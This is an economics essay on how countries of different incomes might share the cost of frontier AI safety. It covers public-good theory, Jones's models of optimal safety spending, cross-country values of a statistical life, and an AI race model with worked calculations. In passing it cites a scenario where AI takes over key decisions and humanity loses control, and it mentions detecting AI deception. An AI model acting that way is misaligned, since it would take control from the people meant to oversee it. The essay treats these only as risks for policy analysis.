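# How Countries Could Share the Cost of Frontier AI Safety

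## Why one country's AI safety spending protects others

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, mostly in the United States and China, but a catastrophe caused by one of these systems could harm people almost anywhere. Preventing one takes money, computing power and time. The practical question is whether the countries where the companies work should pay for this, or everyone who would be safer as a result. Governments have faced similar questions about the ozone layer, the climate and infectious disease. The question is new for AI, and little formal research combines national income, AI risk and bargaining.

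A government can deal with some AI harms under its own law because the damage occurs in one place, as when a self-driving car crashes or a hiring program treats some applicants unfairly. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) reserve the word "catastrophic" for risks that spread widely across the world and affect about a tenth of its people, some 800 million today, but from which humanity could eventually recover. Their historical examples include the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people. The ways they list that AI might lead to something comparable include helping to design new pathogens and automating attacks on critical infrastructure.

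Safety investment is the money and computing power that a company or government spends, and the delay it accepts, to lower the chance of such a catastrophe. Some of the spending goes on research into why systems misbehave and how people can control them, some on testing, and some on security to stop thieves from copying a dangerous model. A company that delays a system for three months of checks loses three months of sales and perhaps its lead over a rival, and its government may worry about losing a lead over another government. National safety budgets record the research and part of the testing but not the delay, which may well cost more than everything else.

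### Three positions, and the incomes behind them

The United States is rich and hosts most of the frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. China also hosts some, such as DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, but its people earn far less. Most other countries, rich or poor, have none. (Britain is a borderline case because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but an American owner.) The American and Chinese governments can order their developers to test more or to wait. Governments such as India's and Ethiopia's lack that control, but they can contribute money and researchers, set conditions on AI sold in their own markets, and put pressure on the governments that have it.

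The World Bank released the newest national figures, for 2025, on July 1, 2026 with its *WDI Quarterly Update* (2026). In the table, income per person is gross national income divided by population, and total output is gross domestic product. The shares use the world total of $118.35 trillion from the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026).

| Country | Income per person | Total output | Share of world output |
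|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $88,810 | $30.8 trillion | 26% |
| China | $14,230 | $19.5 trillion | 16.5% |
| India | $2,760 | $4.0 trillion | 3.3% |
| Ethiopia | $1,110 | $0.13 trillion | 0.1% |

A "lower-income country" here is one whose income per person is below that of the country it is compared with, though its total economy may still be very large. At market exchange rates, average income in the United States is a little over six times that in China, 32 times that in India and 80 times that in Ethiopia. The gaps are narrower after adjusting for local prices. China's economy is still nearly two-thirds the size of the American one, because China has so many more people.

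China is not poor by world standards either. Its income per person is almost exactly the world average and less than $150 below the high-income threshold of $14,375 in Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026). Ethiopia's is just under $1,175, the upper limit for low-income countries. These classifications inform which countries can get cheap loans and development aid, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026).

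A country's total output limits how much its government could spend on AI safety, while income per person affects how much it would choose to spend. This is because poorer people will pay less for a small reduction in their risk of death, an amount economists express as the value of a statistical life.

### Public goods and free riding

If an American laboratory uses American public money to find a reliable way to detect when an AI model is deceiving its users, people in China or Kenya who use systems with that detector become safer without paying for it. Economists call this an external benefit, a gain to people who neither took part in the decision nor shared its cost. A government that counts only the gain to its own citizens will spend less than would be best for the world.

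A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for anyone else, and that nobody can be stopped from using. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) compares public goods with other kinds of goods. An oil reserve meets neither condition. Anyone can catch fish in the open ocean, but the fish run out. A satellite network can serve one more user at no loss to the rest, but its owner can lock out people who do not pay. A stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world war meet both conditions for the whole world, which makes them global public goods.

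AI safety involves both private and public goods. Chips, research money and specialists are private goods, because what one laboratory uses another cannot. Research findings are harder to contain, particularly in a field used to open publication, though patents and secrecy can hold them back for a while. A lower chance of worldwide catastrophe is fully a public good, because the countries that paid to prevent an engineered pandemic could not keep the protection to themselves.

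A country can therefore free ride, enjoying the protection while leaving the cost to others. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a safety programme costs $10 billion and reduces the risk of catastrophe by an amount worth $40 billion to the world, and each country's part of that benefit matches its share of world output. The United States then gains about $10.4 billion, China $6.6 billion, India $1.3 billion and Ethiopia $43 million. Because the United States gains slightly more than the full cost, it might pay for everything, and the rest of the world would receive nearly $30 billion of benefit for free. If the programme cost $12 billion instead, it would still be worth more than three times its cost, but no single country would gain enough to fund it alone, and without some agreement it probably would not happen.

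The economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a good to supply it whatever the others do. The United States is that member in the $10 billion version. Blomquist and colleagues think great powers may be in the same position for part of AI safety. A great power might, for instance, set and enforce standards mainly for its own advantage and also protect other countries by doing so. They add that a power acting alone can also provoke its rivals into racing harder, which undoes some of the benefit.

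AI is a harder case than clean air because a government that spends on safety may fear that its competitor will put the same resources into offensive AI or economic advantage. Blomquist and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by holding back, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both contributed than if neither did.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party would gain by changing only its own. It describes what countries do when each decides separately. The Nash bargaining solution is a rule for dividing the gains when countries negotiate. It selects the agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without a deal. In the $12 billion example, nobody paying is an equilibrium, even though many ways of splitting the bill would leave every country better off.

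### When efforts add up, and when one effort decides

The example treated safety as a single purchase, but in practice countries make separate efforts, and their protection depends on how those efforts combine. Suppose two countries' efforts measure 8 and 2 on a common scale.

If efforts add up, the world gets 10, and one more unit is worth the same wherever it comes from. Much shared research works like this, since accident records, tests for dangerous abilities and studies of how models fail accumulate no matter who produces them. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of jointly developing standards for assessing safety. They liken this to controlling the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, where both producing and consuming countries had to take part. It makes sense for many countries to pay, each according to its means or its benefit, and the work can be done wherever good researchers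 cost least. Countries have a strong temptation to free ride, since any one country's absence takes away only a little.

If the weakest effort decides, the world gets 2, and the more careful country could double its effort and gain nothing. Suppose every developer but one checks whether its models would help someone make a biological weapon, and that one releases its model for anyone to download. However thorough the other checks are, they don't protect against misuse of that model. Blomquist and colleagues compare this to disease surveillance, which has to cover every country because an outbreak can start in any of them. Money is most useful where effort is lowest, which may be in the country least able to pay. A richer country then has a selfish reason to pay for safety work in a poorer one, even a rival. This is probably the simplest economic argument for funding safety work abroad.

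This argument holds only where a lack of money keeps safety effort low. In the summer of 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, graded seven developers on how well they had prepared for extreme risks. In the results that Grey and Segerie reproduce, the best grade was a D, for Anthropic. Two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, scored zero, but Meta also got an F despite being among the richest companies in the world. Lack of money therefore cannot be the whole explanation, although the grades depend partly on the strategies that companies state and may be unfair to a company that says little about its work. A developer that is careless because it wants to win a race may take a subsidy and keep racing unless somebody can check what it does.

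If protection depends only on the best effort, the world gets 8, and the smaller country's 2 adds nothing. This case fits a breakthrough that everyone can copy, such as a practical way to prove mathematically that an AI system will behave as its designers specified. It makes sense to concentrate resources on the teams most likely to succeed, which will usually be in a country that already has the chips and the specialists. Other countries do better to help pay for those teams than to run small programmes of their own. Free riding does the least damage in this case, because a rich country may want the breakthrough badly enough to fund the work alone. But once the method exists, other countries benefit only if the country that has it is willing to release it and they can afford to use it.

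Blomquist and colleagues offer this division as a guide to strategy and do not estimate how much safety work falls under each heading. A single measure can move from one heading to another. For example, a new way of making models resist manipulation is a best-effort good until someone finds it. After that, protection depends on the weakest effort, because the method protects nobody from a developer who does not use it. Who should pay also changes, from the country most able to discover the method to whoever gains most when the last developer adopts it.

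### Reservations about the public-good label

Scientists on both sides of the US–China rivalry have described AI safety as a global public good. In September 2024 a group of Chinese and Western researchers issued a statement in Venice calling for it to be recognized as one, and a Chinese report with a similar theme had come out in Shanghai that July. Blomquist and colleagues, sixteen authors whose institutions include Oxford, Tsinghua University and the Carnegie Endowment, see the appeal of the label but devote much of their paper to what could go wrong.

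One concern is that treating safety as a joint project of humanity lets a company excuse its own inaction by pointing to everyone else's. Leading developers and their governments create most of the risk and have the most power to reduce it, so there is a clear moral case for expecting them to act. This concern is fair, but it is more about how to divide the cost than about whether safety is a public good. Clean air is a public good too, and governments still charge polluters. A state could make its developers pay for testing their own systems and also join other states in funding research that no company would do for itself.

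The authors think it could help somewhat to start with national rules that later grow into international ones. Nuclear safety developed this way, as the Three Mile Island accident led to domestic improvements in the United States before it contributed to international standards. Aviation and food safety followed a similar course. But those industries learned from accidents the world could recover from, and the authors warn that there may be less chance to correct mistakes, or none, once advanced AI systems are in use.

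A second difficulty, which they call the "safety-capability paradox", is that safety work often also makes AI more powerful. Tools for seeing what happens inside a model help its overseers, but they may also help engineers build a stronger model. The same is true of research on alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend) and of improvements in reliability. A government may therefore refuse to share such work with a rival. The overlap also lets companies present capability advances as safety work, a practice known as safety-washing. Other safety work is easier to separate from capabilities: tests of safety properties, tools that detect harmful output, incident response plans, shutdown mechanisms and access controls.

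This distinction matters for funding, though Blomquist and colleagues do not spell out how. A company earns something back from safety work that also improves its product, so it will do a fair amount of that work unaided. It earns much less from a shutdown mechanism or an incident plan, which rivals could share at little risk. The case for joint international funding is therefore strongest for work that can be separated from product development. Alignment research is harder to place, because the world may need more of it than companies will pay for, yet governments will hesitate to give it away. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that companies may invest less if they must share every advance while bearing the whole cost of development.

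The paper's remaining concern is equity, because safety rules may slow access to frontier AI for countries that had no part in building it. Poorer countries had a similar fear that limits on emissions would hold back their industry, which the United Nations climate convention addressed with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Some critics reply that safe AI would enrich every economy so much that the division of costs hardly matters. The paper rejects this because a country without a voice now could lose both the early benefits and any influence over later decisions. The equity argument is strong for Ethiopia and India, which have no frontier developers. It is weaker for China, whose income per person gives it a claim to easier terms but whose developers are among those that create the risk.

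## How much a rich and a poorer country would each spend

A poorer country will probably choose to spend less on AI safety than a richer one, but it is harder to say how much less. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calculated what the United States should spend but did not compare countries. A formula in one of his earlier papers makes the comparison possible.

### Jones's estimate for the United States

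Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, begins with the $10 million or so at which American agencies value a statistical life when they write safety rules. If people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 people would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Jones applies the same rate to a 1% chance that AI kills everyone:

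$10 million × 1% = $100,000 per person

American output per person is about $85,000, so this payment is more than a year's output. But it protects perhaps 40 years of remaining life, and people can spread it out. Jones estimates that spending 5% to 10% of income a year could be justified if the catastrophe would come within the next 10 to 20 years. He compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He claims only that societies do make sacrifices on this scale, not that 4% was the right amount.

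The multiplication applies the $10 million figure to a much larger risk than those it is based on. Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019) explain in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* that the value of a statistical life is the rate at which people trade money for a small change in risk. Someone who would pay $1,000 to reduce their risk by 1 in 10,000 might not pay $100,000 for a 1% reduction, which is a hundred times larger, because each further payment would mean giving up things that matter more.

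The multiplication also assumes that the money removes the whole risk. Jones's full model drops both assumptions. A typical person divides income between consumption and safety for one period, at the end of which the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. Giving up consumption hurts more as less of it remains. The best division is the one at which the last dollar does equal good in either use, which Jones writes as

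s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income that goes to safety, η is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1% more, δ is the risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life as a multiple of a year's consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 per person a year, so valuing a remaining life at $10 million makes V about 180. With a risk of 1% and an η of 0.01, which Jones considers a cautious guess, the right-hand side comes to 1.8%.

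Nobody has measured η, so Jones bases his main results on explicit assumptions about how much spending reduces the risk. In the baseline, the risk of catastrophe is 1% without any spending, and no amount of spending can remove more than half of it. Spending one entire year's GDP on safety would remove half of the removable risk. Any catastrophe would come in ten years. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for those ten years. The share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, or if a statistical life is worth only $5 million, and to 10.2% if the catastrophe would come in 20 years. It rises to 29.5% if people care modestly about future generations, whom the baseline ignores.

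Under some assumptions, the best amount to spend is zero. Jones's rough test multiplies what people would pay to eliminate the removable risk by the effectiveness of spending. If the product is below 1, even the first dollar is better spent on something else. The baseline product is 3. If spending were only a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6, and a sensible government would spend nothing despite a 1% chance of extinction.

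Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including an initial risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When he allowed an initial risk of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". For scale, 1% of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

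These averages depend on the ranges Jones chose. The value of a statistical life is based on more than 200 studies, but the effectiveness of safety spending is an assumption, and the result is very sensitive to it. I therefore take the calculation as good evidence that large spending could be worthwhile, but weak evidence for any particular percentage.

### Why tolerance for risk falls as income rises

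Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which appeared in a journal in 2024, takes up a different choice. Suppose AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but also brings a small chance each year of killing everyone. How long should a society go on using it? The answer depends on how much a year of life is worth compared with a year of consumption:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

In this formula c is a person's yearly consumption, u(c) is the well-being that a year at that level brings (with death counted as zero), and u′(c) is the extra well-being from one more dollar. Dividing by u′(c) converts well-being into dollars, and dividing by c converts the dollars into years of consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption per person at about $40,000, which makes v about 6. (The consumption figure is lower than in his 2025 paper, but the difference does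 not matter here.)

The expected loss from using the AI for another year is the yearly risk multiplied by v, and the gain is the growth rate. A society should therefore continue as long as the risk is below the growth rate divided by v, so a society with a higher v will stop at a lower risk.

Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that each doubling of income adds the same amount. In that case the formula becomes

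v = ū + ln c

where ū is a constant. If average American consumption counts as 1, ū is 6. As people get richer, v goes up for two connected reasons: a year of life contains more to enjoy, and one more dollar adds less to it. Jones concludes that people in the poorest countries would be more willing to gamble with their lives for much higher living standards. He says the same of low-income people in the United States, so a national average can hide a good deal of disagreement.

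### A worked example with two countries

The following calculation applies Jones's formula to two invented countries, and is not one he published. The richer country has a v of 6. The poorer one has four times as many people and 18% of the income per person. These proportions are close to those of the United States and China, whose income per person is about 16% of the US level at market exchange rates.

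In the poorer country, v is 6 + ln 0.18, or about 4.3. For the same small reduction in risk, its people would give up a share of income about 71% as large (4.3 divided by 6). Their income is 18% as large, so in dollars each person would pay about 13% as much, or roughly $13,000 compared with Jones's $100,000. With four times as many people paying, the national total would be about half the richer country's.

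Suppose lower local prices give people in the poorer country 36% of the richer country's standard of living. Then v is about 5, and the share of income the poorer country would spend rises to 83% of the richer country's share. Its total spending, measured in the dollars used to buy chips or foreign research, rises from about half of the richer country's total to about 60%.

The two countries would also disagree about which risks to take, even if neither made a mistake by its own standards. With growth of 10% a year, the richer country should stop using the AI once the yearly risk exceeds about 1.7%, and the poorer one once it exceeds about 2.3%. At a yearly risk of 2%, the richer country would want to stop immediately, while the poorer one would want to continue for about seven years, until its income had doubled, and would accept a 13% chance of extinction over that time.

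These results depend on using the logarithm. Economists use a number, often written γ, for how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The logarithm corresponds to a γ of 1, while Jones's 2025 model uses 2. With a γ of 2, the formula is v = 7c − 1, and v in the poorer country drops to 0.26. People there would then trade a year of life for about three months' consumption, which makes no sense, because losing the year means losing all the consumption in it. Jones notes that v should arguably not go below 1. A γ of 2 may describe one country's choices reasonably well, but it works poorly for comparing countries with such different incomes.

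If each government decides separately what to spend, a moderate difference in willingness to pay can leave the richer country paying for everything and the poorer one paying nothing. This happens in Jones's baseline model if the poorer country has a value of life 71% as large relative to income and an economy 72% as large, and the two countries' spending adds up. If each country were the only one paying, the poorer one would do best to spend about 11% of its output and the richer one 15.8%. But once the richer country spends its 15.8%, another dollar spent on safety is worth only about 73 cents to the whole population of the poorer country, so the poorer country spends nothing. The richer country has no reason to change its own spending either, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

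The exact shares are not very reliable because they depend on all of Jones's assumptions and mix two of his models. The general pattern is more reliable. When the two countries' efforts add together, the country that gains more from the next dollar spent tends to keep paying after the other has stopped.

### What people pay to avoid risk in different countries

We can check the example against research on what people in different countries pay for safety, using the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life. This is the percentage by which that value rises when income rises by 1%. If it is 1, rich and poor people give up the same share of income for the same reduction in risk. If it is above 1, poorer people give up a smaller share, and if it is below 1, a larger one. The logarithmic formula implies an elasticity of about 1.2 between the two invented countries.

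Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, collected 953 estimates from 68 studies of the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs. They found an income elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and about 1.1 in the other 13 countries. The margin of error for the second figure includes 1.0, which they recommend using for simplicity. With an elasticity of 1.0, they put the average value of a statistical life at $6.4 million in high-income countries, $1.2 million in upper-middle-income countries and $107,000 in low-income countries. The figure for the poorest countries is an extrapolation, because India and Pakistan were the only two of the 13 countries that were not high-income.

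Surveys that ask people what they would pay give a similar result. *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2018) estimates an elasticity of about 0.55 in richer countries and 1.0 in poorer ones.

Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe suspect that the true elasticity for poorer countries is higher. Americans will pay close to $1,000, under 2% of their income, to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. In the poorest countries $1,000 is most or all of a year's income, and food and shelter come first. Robinson and colleagues found 26 usable studies from countries that had been low- or middle-income at some time in the previous 20 years. After they set aside the results they thought implausible, the rest implied elasticities from 1.1 to 2.6, with an average of 1.5. That average is partly a product of their choice to exclude every result in which the value of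 life was higher relative to income than it is in the United States, because those are the results that would imply an elasticity below 1. They report that recent reviews generally recommend 1.0 to 1.2 for lower-income countries.

The table shows what these elasticities would mean for the two invented countries. Each figure is a percentage of the richer country's.

| Income elasticity | Share of income | Dollars per person | National total |
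|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 18% | 72% |
| 1.2 | 71% | 13% | 51% |
| 1.5 | 42% | 8% | 31% |

There is therefore strong evidence that people in a poorer country would each pay fewer dollars, but fairly weak evidence that they would give up a smaller share of their income. It is quite possible that people in a country like China would give up the same share as people in a richer country.

The uncertainty is much greater for the poorest countries. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026) gives estimates for 182 countries in international dollars, which adjust for local prices. With an elasticity of 1.0, a statistical life is worth 10.29 million in high-income countries and 360,000 in low-income ones. With 1.5, the low-income figure is only about 60,000. The paper presents these as interim estimates, not as the World Health Organization's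 recommended method. The studies behind all such figures deal with risks like those of work, roads and pollution, so applying them to an AI catastrophe is a further extrapolation.

### Other reasons a poorer country might spend less

A government may spend little on AI safety because it is short of money, rather than because of how its citizens value a year of life. Its citizens might be willing to pay for more safety, but the government may struggle to collect taxes or borrow, and have teachers and hospitals to fund first. This explanation is plausible for Ethiopia, where 0.01% of total output is about $13 million, but much less so for China, where it is nearly $2 billion.

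Impatience could matter about as much as income. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year, so a benefit ten years away keeps 90% of its value. At 5% a year, it would keep 60%. A government that used the higher rate would value the same reduction in risk about two-thirds as much, close to the 71% in the worked example. But impatience could be counted twice, because what people will pay to avoid a risk today already reflects how they feel about their future.

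*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) shows that the risk of extinction can itself make people impatient. If everyone may be dead in twenty years, it makes sense to enjoy things now, which weakens the case for paying to prevent the catastrophe. Parents can partly offset their own mortality by leaving something to their children, but not if extinction kills their children too. This may help explain why the whole world spends too little, but it doesn't explain why two countries facing the same extinction risk would spend different amounts, unless people in one of them take that risk more seriously.

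The effect of expected AI-led growth is harder to separate from that of income. Under Jones's rule, a country with a v of 4.3 that expects 10% growth will accept a yearly risk of up to 2.3%, and so will a country with a v of 6 that expects 14% growth. An observer who saw only the government's decision could not tell which combination explained it. Expected health gains would also raise the acceptable risk. In a version of the model with a γ of 2 and 10% growth, Jones finds that society should accept a one-time extinction risk of up to 4.9%, or up to 29% if AI also halved the ordinary death rate. A country with poor medical care might reasonably expect more from AI doctors and new drugs than a country that already has good hospitals.

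A country with few AI specialists may also get little safety for its money, and Jones's rough test shows how much this could matter. The product that has to exceed 1 is 3 for the richer country, but about 1.5 for the poorer one acting alone. If spending became a third less effective, the poorer country would be close to the point where it should spend nothing, whereas the richer country would reach that point only if effectiveness fell by two-thirds. But a lack of specialists explains low spending at home better than it explains a refusal to help pay for research elsewhere. This explanation hardly applies to China, which has its own frontier developers.

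The country's other spending can help separate some of these explanations. If low income is the cause, the country should also spend less per person on road safety, clean air and protection against pandemics. If optimism about AI is the cause, the country should be reluctant to pay for AI safety but not for these other protections. The cause affects what might change the country's choice. Money helps a government that is poor or short of funds. A government that expects AI to transform its economy will want some assurance that it can still have the benefits, and one without specialists needs people and training.

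None of these explanations accounts for low spending in the United States, which by Jones's figures also spends far less than its own citizens' safety would justify. Income can help explain why some countries spend less than others, but it can't be the main reason spending is low everywhere.

### Ability to pay and the worth of a life

Many readers will object to valuing a life in a poor country at a few per cent of a life in a rich one. The usual reply is that the figures describe what people can afford, not what their lives are worth. *The global COVID-19 mortality cost report card* gives this reply, and puts the worldwide cost of COVID-19 deaths at $29.4 trillion. If it had used the American value for every country, the total would have been $75.8 trillion.

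The reply is mostly right about the worked example. People in the poorer country would pay 13% as many dollars as people in the richer one, mostly because a dollar means about 5.6 times as much to someone with 18% of the income. That difference implies nothing about the worth of anybody's life. The rest of the gap comes from the logarithmic formula, which assumes that a year of life at the lower income contains less well-being, 4.3 units instead of 6. This is a substantive claim about how well poorer people live, and one may reject it. With an elasticity of 1.0, the assumption is unnecessary because the scarcity of dollars explains the whole gap.

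I think the figures are reasonable for predicting what a government will choose, which is how the example uses them. But they are a bad basis for deciding how much protection people deserve. Pega and colleagues advise analysts who use them to show separately how the costs and benefits fall on richer and poorer groups. The choice of figures also affects how much the world as a whole should spend. Their average value for the world is 3.76 million international dollars, against 13.4 million for the United States, so counting every life at the American figure would make the worldwide benefit of preventing a catastrophe about 3.6 times as large.

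A low willingness to pay is also relevant to who should bear the cost. People in the poorer country care about the danger but have more urgent uses for the money, so spending a dollar on safety reduces their well-being more than it would for people in the richer country.

### Larger estimates, and whether growth will close the gap

Some economists would have the world give up much more than Jones suggests. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) imagine a planner who acts for all of humanity and must decide whether to develop AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They assume the economy would grow by 1.75% a year if humans stayed in charge. If AI took over the main decisions, growth could approach the historical pace of improvement in computing hardware, 20% to 30% a year, but people might lose control and die out. They conclude that even a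 low probability of extinction justifies large spending on safety. If no amount of spending can remove the risk, the planner may prefer not to build the technology, and the forgone growth would soon cost far more than 15.8% of GDP.

Growiec and Prettner reach the higher figure because they ask a different question. Jones assumes that society will develop AI, and his baseline counts only people already alive. Growiec and Prettner count the whole future, with discount rates from 0.2% to 5% a year, and let humanity choose not to develop AI. They prefer to assume that γ is above 1, which limits how good life can get, so even enormous wealth cannot make up for a serious chance of extinction. If γ is 1 or less, developing AI can be worth the risk, although the planner would still pay a great deal to make it safer.

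No government is in this planner's position. An American president who counts only American lives has less reason to pay than the planner does. Growiec and Prettner also point out that the decision may fall to a few political leaders and company heads whose careers suggest they are unusually willing to take risks. If so, the average citizen's willingness to pay may have little effect in either country.

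Economic growth could in time narrow the difference between the countries. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that stagnation is not safe when dangerous technology already exists. Growth can lower the total risk by bringing protective technologies sooner and by making society willing to pay more for safety. Risk then follows what they call a Kuznets curve, first rising with technology and later falling as a richer society gives up more consumption to control it. In their model, the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may be high.

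Growiec and Prettner restate the risk formula behind this work as

m = m̃ × C^ε × x^β

where m is the risk of extinction at a given time, C is consumption, x is the fraction of output that society consumes instead of giving up for safety, and m̃, ε and β are constants. To survive indefinitely, a society has to let x shrink towards zero fast enough, which means devoting nearly all of its output to safety in the end. People could still live well if output grew quickly enough.

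In the worked example, if the poorer country's income doubled, each person there would pay about 2.3 times as much. At 5% growth a year, doubling takes 14 years, which is longer than the ten years Jones allows before the danger arrives. A country likely to care more about AI safety once it is richer may therefore start caring too late, which gives other countries a reason to pay for some of its safety work in the meantime.

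The argument also assumes that somebody turns greater willingness to pay into sensible policy. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, an earlier version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) allow that faster growth can increase the danger if policy fails badly enough. In a comment in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model treats policy as if the whole world chose it together, which assumes away almost all of the problem. A world that chose policy together would have no nuclear weapons. Governments built them because they feared each other, and Shulman expects the same fear to drive spending on dangerous AI however rich the countries become.

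## A poorer country racing a richer one

Countries that decide separately may care about who builds the most powerful AI first as well as how dangerous it is. A government in a race may cut its safety investment, or push AI further than it would like, so that a rival doesn't overtake it. A poorer country may race harder because it tolerates more risk. But it often has weaker technology too, and if it is far behind, it may decide that racing isn't worthwhile.

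*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026) combines both effects in one model. It is a draft bachelor's thesis with some misprints and unfinished passages, but its main formulas are simple enough to check by hand.

### The original race model

Currie takes the rules of the race from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In that model, several teams with different capabilities each choose a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. Its AI works with probability s, in which case the winner gets a payoff of 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e ("enmity") is how much the teams mind losing to each other. Otherwise there is a disaster and everyone gets 0.

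Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To win, the second team would have to set its safety lower than the leader's by Δ. It has no reason to do so once its payoff from winning is no higher than its payoff from losing:

s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ/e

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can't raise its safety level above 0.4 without letting the second team overtake it. At that level, the chance of disaster is 60%. A larger lead or less enmity makes the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

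Wealth plays no part in this model, because a successful AI is worth the same to every team.

### How much AI each country would choose

Currie replaces these abstract payoffs with Jones's trade-off between growth and survival. The model has five main quantities:

- a is how much a country uses AI, which one can think of as years of use.
- g is the economic growth that each year of use brings.
- σ is the hazard, roughly the chance in each year of use that AI kills everyone.
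- b is the loser's loss, the fraction by which its consumption falls short of what winning would have brought.
- Δ is the leader's head start, measured in the same units as a.

Consider a country with no rival. If its consumption per person starts at c, where the American average is 1, it reaches c × e^(ga) after a years of AI use. The probability that everyone is still alive is e^(−σa). With the logarithmic measure of well-being, the country wants to maximize

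(ū + ln c + ga) × e^(−σa)

Another year of use adds g to the part in brackets but shrinks the chance of being alive to enjoy it by a fraction σ. The two effects balance when g = σ(ū + ln c + ga). Solving for a gives the country's preferred level of use:

a* = 1/σ − (ū + ln c)/g

This is Jones's stopping rule, solved for the length of AI use.

Currie sets g at 0.1, σ at 0.01 and ū at 6. With these values, the richer country prefers 40 years of AI use, during which its consumption would grow 55-fold and humanity would have a 67% chance of surviving. I applied Currie's formula to a country with 18% of the richer country's income, a figure that is not from Currie. For that country, ln c is about −1.7, so it prefers about 57 years, with a 56% chance of survival.

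### How the leader deters the follower

Now let the richer country start with a lead of Δ. Whichever country has the higher total of starting capability and AI use wins, and a tie goes to the leader. The follower can therefore win only by using AI a little more than Δ years longer than the leader does. Currie shows that the leader always prefers to win. It uses AI at its own preferred level if that is enough to put the follower off, and otherwise goes just far enough that the follower no longer gains by overtaking:

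(ū + ln c + ga) × e^(−σΔ) = ū + ln c + ga + ln(1 − b)

Here a is the leader's AI use and c is the follower's starting consumption. On the left is the follower's position if it overtakes. It avoids the loser's loss, but everyone's chance of survival is lower by the factor e^(−σΔ). On the right it accepts defeat and a smaller share. Solving for a gives the level of AI use at which the race settles:

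a = −ln(1 − b) / (g × (1 − e^(−σΔ))) − (ū + ln c)/g

(The draft prints the inequalities in the follower's decision rule the wrong way round, but its derivation leads to this formula.)

The leader deters its rival by using more of a dangerous technology because AI makes both countries richer. Overtaking always adds the same risk, but a 30% loss of consumption matters less to people who are already rich. Once the follower expects to be wealthy even if it loses, it would rather not risk its survival to gain more. Currie doubts that this would be the main deterrent in practice. Currie expects each further step in AI to be more dangerous than the last, so that overtaking a leader who has gone far becomes too risky.

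Currie uses a loss b of about 0.2 to 0.3, partly because Japan's GDP per person had reached about 77% of the American level by 1980, despite its defeat in the Second World War. Japan's recovery shows that losing need not mean ruin, but one case is weak evidence about how the winner of an AI race would behave.

With b at 0.3 and a lead of 1.8, two equally rich countries end up with AI use of about 140 and a 25% chance of survival. (The draft prints 0.25 and 0.67 with percent signs, but they are fractions.) If the follower has 18% of the leader's income, AI use rises to about 157 and survival falls to 21%. The increase of 17 equals the difference between the levels the two countries would choose for themselves. The race formula does not include the richer country's income. The leader has to use as much AI as it takes to deter a follower that is more willing to gamble, however cautious the leader's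 citizens are.

On the scale where an American's life today counts as 6, the leader's expected well-being is 4.5 in the race, compared with 6.7 if it can stop at 40 years. The follower's is 4.1 in the race, compared with 5.3 if it lets the leader stop at 40. Both would therefore gain a great deal from an agreement not to race. Even a world without AI would be better for both than the race, with the leader at 6 and the follower at 4.3.

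The table shows how changing one number at a time affects the result. The calculations use Currie's formula, but only the row for equal incomes comes from the thesis.

| Race | AI use | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Equal incomes | 140 | 25% |
| Follower has 18% of the leader's income | 157 | 21% |
| Same, but the follower's income doubles | 150 | 22% |
| Same, but the lead shrinks from 1.8 to 1.5 | 197 | 14% |
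| Same, but the loser's loss falls from 30% to 20% | 82 | 44% |
| Same, but AI is twice as dangerous | 58 | 31% |

The follower's income matters much less here than the size of the lead or how the loser is treated. Doubling the income of a country as large as China would be enormously difficult, yet it would raise the chance of survival by only about one percentage point. A believable promise to leave the loser with 80% of what it could have won, instead of 70%, more than doubles the chance of survival.

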